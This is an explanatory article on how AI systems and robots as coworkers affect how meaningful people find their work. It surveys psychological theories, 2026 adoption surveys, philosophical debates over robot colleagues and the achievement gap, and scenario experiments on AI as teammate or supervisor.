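# How AI coworkers and robot colleagues affect the meaningfulness of work

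## What meaningful work is and what roles AI and robots play in it

Meaningful work is work that the person doing it finds significant, worthwhile or purposeful. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by asking people about their jobs. Economists began studying it later, partly because people who see a point in their work tend to put more effort into it. An AI system or robot can now draft the report that a junior colleague used to draft, assign deliveries as a dispatcher once did, or lift a part that two workers used to lift together. These changes may make a job feel more or less worth doing, even if the pay and job title stay the same.

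When a machine takes a place like that, four things can change: which tasks the person still does, how much control they keep, how much contact they have with other people, and how others recognise their work. Most of the research addresses at least one of these. However, much of it concerns factory robots, chat assistants or hypothetical coworkers rather than the AI agents in use in late 2026, so a study's date and the technology it examined matter a good deal.

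### Meaningfulness, satisfaction and engagement

*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) distinguishes work meaningfulness, a judgement about a whole job, from task meaningfulness, the same judgement about one activity. For example, a nurse may find the paperwork pointless but the job deeply worthwhile. The distinction matters most for short experiments, which can change how people see a task but reveal little about how they would see a job after a year.

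Job satisfaction is broader than meaningfulness, since it also depends on pay, conditions and what the person expected of the job. In *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*, Nikolova and Cnossen (2020) give teaching and nursing as examples of jobs that can be high on meaningfulness and low on satisfaction, because the work plainly matters but the daily duties may be stressful and the conditions poor. The reverse case is an office worker with good pay and short hours who writes reports that nobody reads. Nikolova and Cnossen cite an estimate by the economists Robert Dur and Max van Lent that about one employee in ten considers their own job useless. In the European data they analysed, meaningfulness and satisfaction with working conditions had a correlation of 0.33 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so how satisfied people are is a weak guide to how meaningful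 they find their work.

Engagement usually means the energy and enthusiasm people feel while working, but polling companies use the word more loosely. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, reported a fall in engagement as measured by the US polling company Gallup, and pointed to declines in how clearly people know what their employer expects and how much they feel cared about at work. Neither item measures whether people think their work is worth doing, so the fall is not evidence that work has become less meaningful, let alone that AI made it so.

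The AI literature separates meaningfulness from two more related concepts. *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) distinguishes meaningful work from decent work, which offers the reasonable hours, security, fair pay and safe conditions that any job should provide at a minimum. An AI system could shorten someone's hours and still make the job less meaningful. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) measures a job's social value separately from its meaningfulness, because a job can matter a lot to the person who holds it without doing much for society.

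Researchers have not agreed on how to measure meaningful work. Philosophers dispute whether work can be meaningful regardless of what the worker thinks of it, but nearly all the evidence consists of workers' own judgements, often given in answer to very few questions. Nikolova and Cnossen built a 0-to-100 index from two survey statements, one about doing useful work and the other about the feeling of work well done. The median employee scored about 90, and only about 5% disagreed with the statements. Because most employees already score near the top, a new technology could not raise the score much.

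### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Two theories stand behind most of the studies. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, starts from what people need. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs:

- autonomy, or a say over what one does and how;
- competence, the sense of mastering difficult tasks;
- relatedness, which means caring about colleagues and bosses and feeling that they care in return.

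People are unwilling to do a job that meets none of these needs, whatever the wage. If a job partly meets them, people will do it, but for the money. According to the theory, the tasks themselves become meaningful only when the job satisfies all three needs and its purpose fits the worker's own values.

Nikolova and Cnossen tested the theory on 48,420 employees in 30 European countries, using surveys from 2005, 2010 and 2015. The autonomy questions covered matters such as choosing methods, reordering tasks and taking breaks at will. The competence questions covered skills, problem-solving and learning, and the relatedness questions covered help and support from colleagues and the boss. Among otherwise similar employees, those who scored ten points higher on relatedness scored about 1.9 points higher on meaningfulness. The same difference in autonomy went with 1.4 points more meaningfulness,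 and in competence with 0.4. Together, the three factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in meaningfulness that the model explained, with relatedness contributing the most. Income and benefits accounted for less than 0.5%.

The 60% is a share of the variation the model explained, though it is often quoted as a share of all the variation in meaningfulness. The model explained only 20.5% of the differences between people's scores, so the three needs, as the survey measured them, account for about 12%. The low figure for competence may also be partly due to poor measurement, since answers to the competence questions were only loosely consistent with one another. Nikolova and Cnossen stress that the results are correlations. People who care about meaning may seek out jobs with freedom and good colleagues.

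Still, if support from other people is more closely associated with meaningfulness than freedom or skill is, replacing a colleague with a machine could affect how meaningful work feels, even when the worker's own tasks stay the same.

Higher meaningfulness scores were also weakly associated with taking fewer sick days and wanting to retire later. The paper's text gives a difference in preferred retirement age of 2.5 years for every ten points on the index, but the coefficient in its table implies 0.25 years, so the larger figure looks like the result of a misplaced decimal point.

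### The job characteristics model

The other theory, the job characteristics model, starts from the design of the job. Hackman and Oldham (1976) proposed it in *Motivation through the Design of Work* and tested it on 658 employees. It describes a job by five features. Skill variety is the range of abilities the job calls for. Task identity is the extent to which a worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work. Task significance is the effect of the work on other people's lives. Autonomy again means freedom in planning and doing the work, and feedback means information about how well it went.

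Each feature acts through a state of mind. Variety, identity and significance make the work feel meaningful, autonomy makes the worker feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback lets the worker know what the outcome was. The five ratings combine into a single index:

**Motivating Potential Score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback**

Workers normally rate each feature from 1 to 7, so the score can run from 1 to 343.

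IESE Insight's *How to preserve the meaning of work in the digital era*, an article from a Spanish business school, describes Maya, a copywriter who loved the variety and invention of her job and now spends most of the day checking what a machine has written. The ratings below, invented for a copywriter like her, show how the formula works. One column lowers skill variety by three points, as might happen if AI wrote all the first drafts. Another lowers autonomy by three points, as might happen if software also set the brief, the method and the deadline.

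| | Before | Skill variety down 3 | Autonomy down 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Task identity | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Task significance | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *Average of these three* | *5* | *4* | *5* |
| Autonomy | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Motivating Potential Score** | **120** | **96** | **60** |

A three-point fall in skill variety lowers the score by a fifth, while the same fall in autonomy halves it. Skill variety is averaged with task identity and task significance, so a three-point fall lowers that average by only one point, whereas autonomy multiplies the rest of the score. An equal fall in autonomy lowers the score more whenever the ratings for variety, identity and significance add up to more than the autonomy rating, which is true of nearly any real job.

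Later tests of the model supported the five features but not the multiplication, so the gap between 96 and 60 illustrates the theory but is not a forecast. The score also measures motivation in general. The model ties meaningfulness only to the average of variety, identity and significance, which is unchanged in the autonomy column. Self-determination theory would predict a loss of meaning in that case.

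The theories also differ on colleagues. None of the five features concerns friendship or support. Suppose Maya's favourite colleague leaves and a program takes over that colleague's work without changing any of the five ratings. The score stays at 120, but self-determination theory predicts a loss. A study that measures only job characteristics can therefore miss the effects of losing human contact.

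### What counts as an AI coworker

An AI coworker is an AI system that an employer presents as a member of the team, or that works like one. It can have four kinds of working relationship with a human colleague.

A *tool* does one thing at a time when a person asks, and the person decides what to do with the result. A *subordinate* takes on a whole assignment and hands it back for review. A *teammate* works with a person on the same problem, and both contribute to the result. A *superior* assigns, monitors or judges the work. In an example from the IESE article, Jay, a self-employed delivery driver, chose the job for its freedom and now feels pushed by a platform's algorithm into taking work at all hours. The AI safety systems that Nikolova studied also act as superiors, since they take over monitoring that a human supervisor would otherwise do. In mixed arrangements, the system detects a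 hazard and a human supervisor decides what to do about it.

These roles describe who directs whom, and the same software can fill several of them in a week. Ranking above the machine doesn't guarantee a person a better job. Maya, for example, has the final say over the machine's copy, but that is the work she finds dull.

The machines also differ. An *industrial robot* is a programmable machine that grasps or moves objects in production, often with no social role. A *service robot* works among customers, patients or staff, carrying meals in a restaurant or supplies in a hospital. A *chat assistant* such as ChatGPT produces text or other material in reply to a request. An *AI agent* is given a goal and carries out a series of steps towards it, using other software, with less direction from a person. Chat assistants and most current agents use generative AI, which creates new text, images,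 audio or video.

Surveys do not always distinguish AI software from robots. The European Union's yearly survey of firms counts eight technologies as AI, including text mining, speech recognition, and autonomous robots and vehicles. Other surveys ask workers only about generative AI, so two figures for "AI at work" may describe quite different interactions with machines.

### How common AI is at work in 2026

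Many people use AI at work, but most of them use it for a small part of the week. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026 for *Mind the Gap* (2026). In the United States, 43% used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the European countries, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

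Generative AI use looks more modest when measured in hours. It took up 5.2% of all US working time, counting non-users as zero. That is about two hours of a 40-hour week per worker, or roughly five per user. Bick and colleagues regard their adoption figures as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into a search engine or another program.

According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of survey indicators, 53% of US employees used some form of AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026. Only 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other industries. If a coworker is someone a person deals with every day, about one US employee in six uses AI often enough for it to count as one, and many of them use it purely as a tool.

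AI adoption is also limited within occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. People with the same job title often differ in whether they use AI at work.

So far, AI users notice more change in their tasks than in their dealings with other people. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. In a May 2026 Gallup survey, 65% of employees whose organisations had brought in AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

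### How to read the studies

In a scenario experiment, people judge a workplace from a description or video, and researchers randomly assign them to versions with different details. The researchers can therefore attribute differences between the groups' judgements to those details, but the participants are judging a job they have only imagined.

A survey can show that using AI and finding work meaningful occur together, but not whether either causes the other. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that US employees who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already. A survey could therefore find that AI users are happier in their work even if AI had not benefited them.

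Nikolova and colleagues told some participants that AI had written a set of slogans, and told others that a human professional had written the same ones. The AI label lowered task meaningfulness by 0.07 standard deviations. Researchers often report effects in this unit, which is based on how widely people's scores spread around the average; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who scored higher than 50% of the group would score higher than 47% after a fall of 0.07, compared with 21% after a fall of 0.8.

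## Why artificial colleagues might add meaning or take it away

Philosophers have supplied many of the reasons to expect machine colleagues to change how meaningful a job feels. The debate took shape around 2020 and was first about robots, but by 2025 it also covered chat assistants and AI agents. These arguments help in interpreting the evidence because the same result can have different causes. If people take less pride in their work after a machine joins the team, their tasks may have become duller, or they may miss the human colleague it replaced.

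### Five aspects of meaningful work

Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020), in *Robots in the Workplace*, identify five aspects of meaningful work: purpose, relationships with other people, using and developing one's skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. They conclude that robots can have significant good and bad effects. Relationships, skills and autonomy correspond roughly to the three needs in self-determination theory, and purpose is close to task significance in the job characteristics model. Neither theory includes recognition as a separate element. Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, apply a similar list to AI software, and their examples show how it could strengthen or weaken each aspect.

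Work has a purpose when people can see the good it does, and a machine can increase that good. Corti, an AI system for emergency call centres, analyses what callers say, assesses how serious their condition is and recommends a response. An operator who makes better decisions with its help has more reason to think the job matters. But a machine can also distance workers from the people they serve. Bankins and Formosa cite research on metro drivers who moved to overseeing driverless trains. Their administrative responsibilities grew, but they were no longer directly responsible for passengers' safety, and they found the work less significant. Scientists could have a similar experience with AlphaFold, an AI system that works out the structure of proteins. It brings the new treatments they want closer, but they may wonder what they themselves are contributing.

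For many people, work is the easiest place to build relationships, according to *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, a paper on the ethics of workplace technology. An AI system could add to those relationships if someone has to train colleagues to use it. It could also remove the small exchanges that relationships grow from, as when a new employee asks a chatbot a question they would once have taken to a colleague in the next office. AI can also set groups of workers against each other. In a call centre where software evaluates every call, the operators may feel spied on, while the quality staff get better information for training them.

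People can gain skills by learning to interpret a machine's output, or by spending the time it saves on harder problems. The risk of losing skills is greatest for people who have spent years learning what the machine now does, such as scientists trained in the experiments that AlphaFold can replace. Bankins and Formosa see little harm in losing simple skills, which people can practise elsewhere, but worry more about losing judgement, intuition and ethical thinking. They add that people who depend on a system they cannot explain may feel less competent, even if their results improve.

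A machine can support someone's self-esteem and recognition by helping them produce work that others admire and by offering encouragement. But others may give the machine the credit, and fewer people may be left who know the job well enough to judge the work. The philosophers Monika Betzler and Jörg Löschke argue that praise from a colleague is especially valuable because the colleague knows which parts were difficult. *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues* (Bieber and Unruh, 2025) extends their account.

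Workers have more autonomy when software sorts their email and leaves them more time for work they would choose to do, but less when it monitors them. Bankins and Formosa cite AI cameras in Amazon delivery vehicles and systems that measure how engaged people look in online meetings, which may lead people to act attentive for the camera. Dependence is a less obvious risk, because people who can no longer do their job without a system have less control than they seem to.

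### Relief from repetitive work

Companies often say that machines will take over the dull parts of a job and leave people the interesting ones. *Care Ethics and the Future of Work* quotes Walmart's promise that a store robot called Freddy would mean "less drudgery" and more satisfying jobs. According to *The Wonderful Machines*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, the Victorian designer and socialist William Morris also thought that machines could have rid people of repulsive labour if "just and foreseeing men" had controlled them, but he believed they had made work more degrading instead. More recently, the British politician Jo Swinson said in a parliamentary report on AI that the technology gives people more time for meaningful work, leisure, family and friends. More time with family may be worth having, but it does not make the job itself more meaningful.

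Whether the job improves depends on how the worker spends the saved hours. Suppose a nurse spends 30 hours a week with patients and 10 on paperwork, and rates the two activities 8 and 2 out of 10 for meaningfulness. The average, weighted by hours, is 6.5. If software takes over the paperwork and the nurse spends all 40 hours with patients, the average rises to 8. If the nurse instead spends the ten hours checking the software's paperwork, and rates that 2 as well, the average stays at 6.5. If the software produces so many documents that checking them takes 15 hours, the average falls to 5.75. These figures are invented, and people do not judge a job only by averaging its tasks, but the example shows why automation adds meaning only if the machine takes the less worthwhile tasks and better ones fill the time.

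Easy tasks may also help people with the rest of their work. If software settles all of an insurance clerk's simple claims and leaves only the disputed ones, the clerk's average case becomes more interesting. But the simple claims may have given the clerk a rest between arguments, and new clerks may have learned the job on them. A day of nothing but disputes could leave someone too tired to care about any of them. How much this matters will vary, since some people would happily give up those breaks for more interesting work.

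Bankins and Formosa distinguish three ways AI can affect the work left for people. It can replace some of a person's tasks, require the person to tend it, or amplify what the person already does. They divide tending into "managing" the machine, which is varied and skilled, and "minding" it, which is routine.

| Path | What the person does | Expected effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Moves to other tasks in the same line of work | Gain or no change if the new tasks are at least as demanding and significant; loss if they are more routine |
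| Managing the machine | Coordinates, trains and explains the system | More variety and skill, but often more distance from the people the work serves |
| Minding the machine | Labels data or checks output in small, separate pieces | Loss in nearly every respect |
| Amplifying | Does the same job with better information | Gain, provided the person can understand the system |

A maths app that takes over some classroom exercises is an example of replacement. The teacher may then coach pupils individually, which could well be better work. Bankins and Formosa give no data of their own and propose these effects as relationships for others to test.

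They also limited their analysis to narrow AI, which works only within a restricted domain. AI agents make the line between managing and minding harder to draw. A lawyer who decides how to approach a contract, has an agent draft it and sends back weak clauses is managing the agent. Another lawyer with the same job title and software who approves forty finished contracts a day is closer to minding it. Bankins and Formosa expected minding to fall mainly on lower-paid workers, whose tasks companies often outsource. That seems less certain now that AI drafts text. Maya, the copywriter, is a skilled professional who spends most of the day minding a machine by checking its copy.

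### Can a robot be a good colleague?

Besides changing a person's tasks, control and contacts, a machine might also matter as company. In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, Nyholm and Smids (2020) start from the fact that some people already treat robots as valued colleagues. Soldiers, for example, have given "fallen" military robots funerals and medals. Good colleagues are widely thought to make work more meaningful, so it matters whether these soldiers are mistaken in treating robots as colleagues.

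Nyholm and Smids answer by listing what people expect of a good colleague and checking whether a robot could provide it. On The Ethics Blog (2020), the ethicist Pär Segerdahl restates their criteria. A good colleague:

- works well with others to achieve goals;
- chats and helps to keep work pleasant;
- treats others with respect and does not bully them;
- gives support when someone needs it;
- learns and develops with others;
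- is consistently at work and reliable;
- adapts to how others are doing and shares their work-related values;
- perhaps socialises a little.

Nyholm and Smids argue that people expect less of a colleague than of a friend or partner. People mostly expect a colleague to behave well in particular situations at work, whatever the colleague thinks or feels. Many robots therefore already meet several of these expectations, and future robots should meet more.

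Some of the criteria seem to require only behaviour. A hospital robot that always arrives with the right supplies is reliable, whether or not it has any experiences. Support is less clear, because advice about a spreadsheet is just as useful from a program, but comfort after a bad appraisal seems to depend on somebody caring. Shared values are a harder requirement still, since software can act in line with a hospital's concern for its patients without being concerned about anyone. Bieber and Unruh write that Nyholm and Smids themselves regard socialising as a trickier requirement for robots.

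Segerdahl accepts that employers already ask people for behaviour and not for feelings. A local grocery manager once advertised for staff who "like people", using the quotation marks because a friendly manner was enough. Segerdahl worries that surface friendliness could become so common that everyone forgets how it differs from actually liking people.

Whether a robot can be a colleague at all depends on how "colleague" is defined. Betzler and Löschke name three things that colleagues may share: the kind of work they do, an institution or purpose, and a level of status or responsibility. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* treats all three as requirements, which would exclude any AI system without an employee's standing. But Betzler and Löschke's own definition, as Bieber and Unruh quote it, joins the three with "and/or", so an AI system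 that drafts the same contracts as a lawyer could qualify.

Bieber and Unruh make the fullest case against Nyholm and Smids, and they include AI systems without bodies. They ask what people gain from good relationships with colleagues and whether a machine could provide it. They argue that current and foreseeable AI systems have no inner life, cannot choose their own long-term goals and do not have the same moral and political standing as people. They discuss six benefits for the individual and find that all of them suffer, some more than others, when the colleague is a machine.

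| Benefit | What a human colleague can give | What limits an AI colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | Puts their own plans aside to help | Has no personal interests to put aside |
| Recognition | Praises the work, knowing how hard it was | Has never found such work hard |
| Emotional support | Listens and sympathises | Can only simulate sympathy |
| Appreciation | Values someone as a particular person | Can only simulate valuing them |
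| Shared experience | Goes through the ups and downs of a project too | Does not go through them |
| Shared achievement | Helps to produce something that neither could alone | Possibly little, depending on the system and the work |

The entry for solidarity shows how the argument works. When a colleague stays late to help finish a report, the help is valuable both because the report gets done and because the colleague gave up an evening. An AI system may finish the report faster, but its help lacks the second kind of value because it doesn't give up an evening.

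John Danaher, a philosopher who has defended friendship with robots, argues that because nobody can see into anyone else's mind, people can only go on how others consistently behave. If a robot behaves like a friend, it can be one. Bieber and Unruh answer with the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero discovers that his friends are actors. His anger would be justified even if they had played their parts perfectly, because people want their friends to really care about them. The comparison does not fully fit AI colleagues, since the actors deceived Truman and an employee may know that a coworker is a program. But that employee still has reason to value the program's sympathy less than a person's, which is all that Bieber and Unruh's argument requires.

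Nyholm has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' view. Bieber and Unruh cite a 2023 paper in which Nyholm argues that robots cannot show solidarity, and a 2024 work suggesting that they may be good colleagues only to a very limited degree. Bieber and Unruh can accept that being a good colleague is a matter of degree, as human colleagues also vary in how supportive they are. But in their view, the nature of AI systems limits how good a colleague they can be, however much their behaviour improves.

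Bieber and Unruh think that even a future system with feelings and goals of its own would have a life too different from a human one to provide all the same benefits. It might exist in several bodies at once, or have no limits on its attention. This argument is weaker than their main one, because they accept that sniffer dogs can give their handlers some emotional support, even though a dog's experience of life is radically different from a person's.

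The central disagreement is over whether a colleague's support must be sincere to be valuable or only has to make the worker feel supported. AI systems without feelings can't offer sincere support, however well they behave, but they might still make workers feel supported. Bieber and Unruh acknowledge that if feeling supported is enough, whether people can feel camaraderie with an AI system becomes an empirical question. That question is also the most relevant to the meaningfulness of work as researchers usually measure it, by asking workers how their job seems to them.

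An AI system that is poor company might do little damage as long as it doesn't replace anyone. Bieber and Unruh therefore think that policy should focus on how AI affects relationships among people and give those relationships strict priority. *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work* (Blog of the APA, 2025) separates the benefits of work that need colleagues from those that do not. A researcher working alone can still become absorbed in a problem and do excellent work, and a freelancer who uses AI tools can still be proud of the result. Solidarity, however, is a relation between people. If that is right, a workplace with few human colleagues could offer interesting tasks and plenty of freedom but still lack something that made the job worthwhile.

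### The achievement gap

In November 2019 Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, retired. Three years earlier he had lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, an AI system from DeepMind. He explained that he could no longer be at the top, even if he were the best human player.

Danaher and Nyholm used this case to introduce the "achievement gap" in a 2021 paper. The gap occurs when machines produce good results and people deserve less credit for them than if they had done the work themselves. It is the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

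On their account, how great an achievement is depends on four things: the value of the result, how far the person brought it about by competence rather than luck, how much effort, time or training they put in, and whether they did it voluntarily. No single condition is decisive. Someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something, and making a task harder for no reason earns no extra praise.

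Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to weaken all of these except the last. Suppose a programmer who used to spend three weeks writing a program now describes it to an AI agent, which writes it in an afternoon. The program may be just as valuable, but the programmer contributed less to it and put in less effort. The programmer's own output is now a page of instructions, which is worth less than the program.

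How much meaning people lose depends on their role in working with the machine. Those who maintain it are like a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't get the applause. Those who follow its instructions lose more. A warehouse worker who walks a route planned by an algorithm may work hard but has no say in the plan. People who direct a machine keep the most, as when engineers design a car that robots build. Danaher and Nyholm treat this as the main exception to their argument, but only a partial one. For example, AlphaGo's programmers directed its development but did not work out its winning moves.

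Directing a machine can be an achievement, just as directing a film can be, even if the director neither acts nor operates the camera. A useful test is whether another competent person with the same system would have got much the same result. If so, the person in charge deserves little credit. They do deserve credit if the result depended on their choosing an unusual goal or rejecting an answer that looked right but was wrong. By this test, a programmer who accepts whatever the agent produces has achieved little, but one who sees that the client needs a different program altogether may have achieved more than they did before using the agent.

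Checking a machine's work can be an achievement and still be a poor source of pride. Catching a dangerous error is valuable and may take years of expertise. But as the machine improves, there will be fewer errors to catch, and a reviewer who finds none in a week has little to show for it. Others may not notice the work at all, since its best outcome is that nothing goes wrong.

Other philosophers have questioned how serious the gap is. Tigard (2021), in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation threatens meaningful work, but finds the idea of a gap much less worrying and says that it rests on conceptual ambiguities. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may make some achievements disappear from the strong claim that it may leave people with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. Lee Sedol's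 retirement can illustrate only the weak claim. Supporting the strong one would require weighing the achievements that machines make possible against those they remove. Bieber and Unruh think that AI colleagues could either increase or reduce opportunities for achievement in teams. AI colleagues can make larger projects possible and require new skills, but they may also make cooperation so easy that it is no longer much of an accomplishment.

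Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, recounts that Knell and Rüther broadened the worry in 2024 by describing "striving gaps", in which AI takes away the value of the process as well as the result. In 2025 Rüther extended the idea to other kinds of meaning that people lose when AI automates a task. These versions are harder to answer by pointing to the skill of directing a machine, because a novelist who guides an AI system to an excellent book may deserve credit for it and still miss doing the writing.

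Danaher and Nyholm suggest that employers could make up for the loss by giving people more autonomy, a friendlier workplace, or a creative part of the product, such as carving a pattern on machine-made furniture. They also suggest that people could take pride in what the team achieves. But they doubt that autonomy and a friendly workplace would mean much to someone whose only contribution is to staple papers together.

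Another reason for doubt is Scripter's (2026) argument that people find meaning in particular activities because of the lives they have led, so an equally good activity may not make up for one they lose. Scripter is mainly discussing people who lose their jobs to AI, and is replying to writers who say they can find meaning in hobbies, family or civic life. The same could be true of someone who keeps the job but loses its central task. A translator with twenty years' experience may find managing translation software less meaningful, even if it is just as skilled by any outside standard.

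### Where the predictions differ

The simplest test of the good-colleague argument would be to give people identical help, telling some that it came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. The two groups should find the collaboration about equally meaningful if behaviour is nearly all that matters, but the AI group should find it less meaningful if people also care what lies behind the behaviour. Finding no difference would show that workers did not mind, but Bieber and Unruh could still argue that they were missing something worth having. A difference on the first day might also disappear after a month of working together.

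Researchers could compare a team that adds an AI system and keeps all its members with a team that replaces one member with the same system. This would help separate a dislike of AI colleagues from the loss of human ones. If only the second team finds its work less meaningful, losing the person is the more likely cause.

Testing the relief argument requires a record of how people spend the hours that AI saves. If the argument holds in its simple form, jobs should become more meaningful wherever AI removes dull tasks. Bankins and Formosa predict a gain only where comparable or better work fills the time, and a loss where people end up minding the machine. If the easy tasks gave people needed rest, people should rate each remaining task more highly but be more tired and find the job as a whole less worthwhile.

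To test for the achievement gap, researchers would have to vary the machine's share of the work while keeping the quality of the result the same. If Danaher and Nyholm are right, people should feel less pride as that share grows. If directing the work is itself an achievement, pride should fall only slightly among people who set the goal and made the difficult choices. If the effort matters too, even they should find the work less meaningful, however proud they are of the result. Researchers would also need to ask onlookers whom they credit, since a worker may feel responsible for a success that everyone else attributes to the machine.

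One way to test Scripter's argument is to compare experienced workers with newcomers. If people value a task partly because of the years they have spent on it, experienced workers should lose more than newcomers when AI takes it over, even if both move to the same new duties. If the new duties are simply worse, newcomers who have tried both should also prefer the old ones.

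## Scenario experiments on AI as coworker, teammate or superior

Several scenario experiments have tested whether people mind having an AI system as a colleague. Shadan Sadeghian and Marc Hassenzahl of the University of Siegen in Germany, who study how people interact with technology, published an early one in March 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months later, so most of their participants had to imagine an AI colleague without having worked with anything similar.

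### Planning a meeting with an AI colleague

The participants were 104 knowledge workers, such as programmers and scientists, according to *Prof. Dr. Shadan Sadeghian*, the University of Siegen's profile of the researcher. They imagined helping to organise a large company meeting. Some had the more meaningful job of preparing the content, and others the routine job of arranging the time and place. A human colleague or an AI system did the other job.

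According to Nikolova and colleagues' summary of the results, participants found the work less meaningful and motivating with the AI system than with a human colleague, whatever their role. They also considered the task less significant and tended to see the system as a tool or subordinate rather than a teammate.

The experiment gave some participants the interesting part of the work and others the routine part, which helped test whether people object to AI only when it takes the interesting work. Participants who prepared the content kept the interesting part and left only the room booking to their colleague, yet the results still favored a human colleague over AI. However, participants rated both tasks at around 5 out of 7 for meaningfulness, so the routine part was not especially dull, and the experiment is weak evidence about AI that takes over work people dislike.

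The result fits Bieber and Unruh's view that a machine cannot give people what a human colleague gives them. But the scenario changed the amount of company as well as the kind of colleague. Participants may have expected to feel lonelier with the software, because planning with a colleague involves some conversation and planning with software may not. Loneliness is a less convincing explanation for the lower rating of the task's significance, since the meeting matters just as much whoever books the room. Participants may have reasoned that a job can't be very important if software can do half of it.

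*Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) reports that robot co-workers weakened people's identification with their work team. But team identification is a measure of belonging, and someone can feel little attachment to a team and still think its work is well worth doing.

Most participants in the meeting experiment wanted to do the tasks they considered important themselves. Sadeghian therefore expects trouble when AI takes over someone's favorite part of a job because the AI seems better equipped for it. An employer who assigns each task to whoever does it fastest could easily do this by accident.

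The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nikolova and colleagues note that earlier scenario studies, including this one, found stronger responses than the 0.07 standard deviations in their own slogan experiment. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but sample size may explain part of the gap. A simple comparison of two groups of 52 people would miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, and would very probably miss one of 0.1. Any clear difference found in a study this small is therefore likely to be large, and may be an overestimate.

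### Is it the teammate or the control?

In 2024 Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, with Alarith Uhde, published a second experiment on how a person and an AI system should share a job, this time planning shifts for hospital nurses. They compared three arrangements. In a supervisory arrangement, the system does the work and a person watches for mistakes. An advisory arrangement relies on recommendations, and in an interactive one the person and the system make the plan together.

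Participants found the job more meaningful, and felt more responsible and satisfied, when they dealt with the system directly, took part in decisions and actions, and remained accountable for the result. Sadeghian's summary was that "people find their work more meaningful when an AI is their teammate", in contrast to the trend of treating AI as an instrument that people supervise.

Making AI a teammate can change several parts of a job at once. Suppose software sends a ward manager a finished rota, which the manager can only approve or return with an error marked. At another hospital, the manager drafts the rota, the software points out that two nurses would go straight from a night shift to an early one, and the manager decides how to fix it. The software is more like a teammate at the second hospital, but the manager there also has more control, uses more of their knowledge of the ward,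 and is more responsible if the rota fails. Any of these differences could make the job feel more worthwhile.

Researchers could test the effect of the label alone by calling the software a teammate in one scenario and a tool in another, while leaving the manager's powers unchanged. A similar study in the *Emerging Scholars' Showcase* randomly assigned 217 people to a scenario that presented AI as either a teammate or a tool, but the wording did not change how they saw it. The researchers then regrouped the participants by their own view of the AI's role. Those who saw the AI as a teammate reported more team cohesion, and the link depended on how much they trusted the system.

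Regrouping people in this way loses the advantage of random assignment. People who already trust AI may be more likely both to call it a teammate and to feel part of a team with it. Cohesion is also different from meaningfulness. The failure of the wording is perhaps the more useful result, because it suggests that an employer can't make software a teammate just by calling it one.

Control therefore looks like the better explanation of the 2024 result. *The New Social Image*, a scenario experiment with 50 participants, found that a less proactive AI generally improved feelings of meaningfulness, whereas people who wanted a fuller teammate should welcome one that takes the initiative. However, no study seems to have varied role and control independently and measured meaningfulness, so the role may also have its own effect.

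Sadeghian and Hassenzahl doubt that designers can treat the two separately. In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction* (2023), they ask the reader to imagine a typewriter that writes by itself. An ordinary typewriter affects how an author writes, but no author feels that it wrote the book. With the autonomous one, the author is left to edit, and "editing is not writing". The author now has a different job, not an easier version of the old one. Even light automation can have this effect. In a study they cite, drivers who used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, found it supportive but got less meaning from driving.

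Their main opponent is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that designers can increase both automation and human control. He rejects the idea that computers are teammates, since people are responsible for what the technology does. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl reply that, in practice, his approach makes people supervisors. People are bad at watching a system for long periods because they get bored, tired and distracted, and they gradually lose the skills they would need to step in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly warns that such jobs can be monotonous, stressful or detached from the expertise that qualified someone for them.

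Sadeghian and Hassenzahl think better explanations from the system would not solve the problem, because following every step as it happened would overwhelm the person in charge. They fear "pseudo-accountability", in which someone answers for a process that they can't really follow. This is also a reason for caution about the 2024 experiment, because participants who read that they were accountable could assume that they also had the time and knowledge to decide well. A real ward manager with three minutes to approve a rota might be accountable without having control, and find that a burden.

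### Prompting a machine or correcting its work

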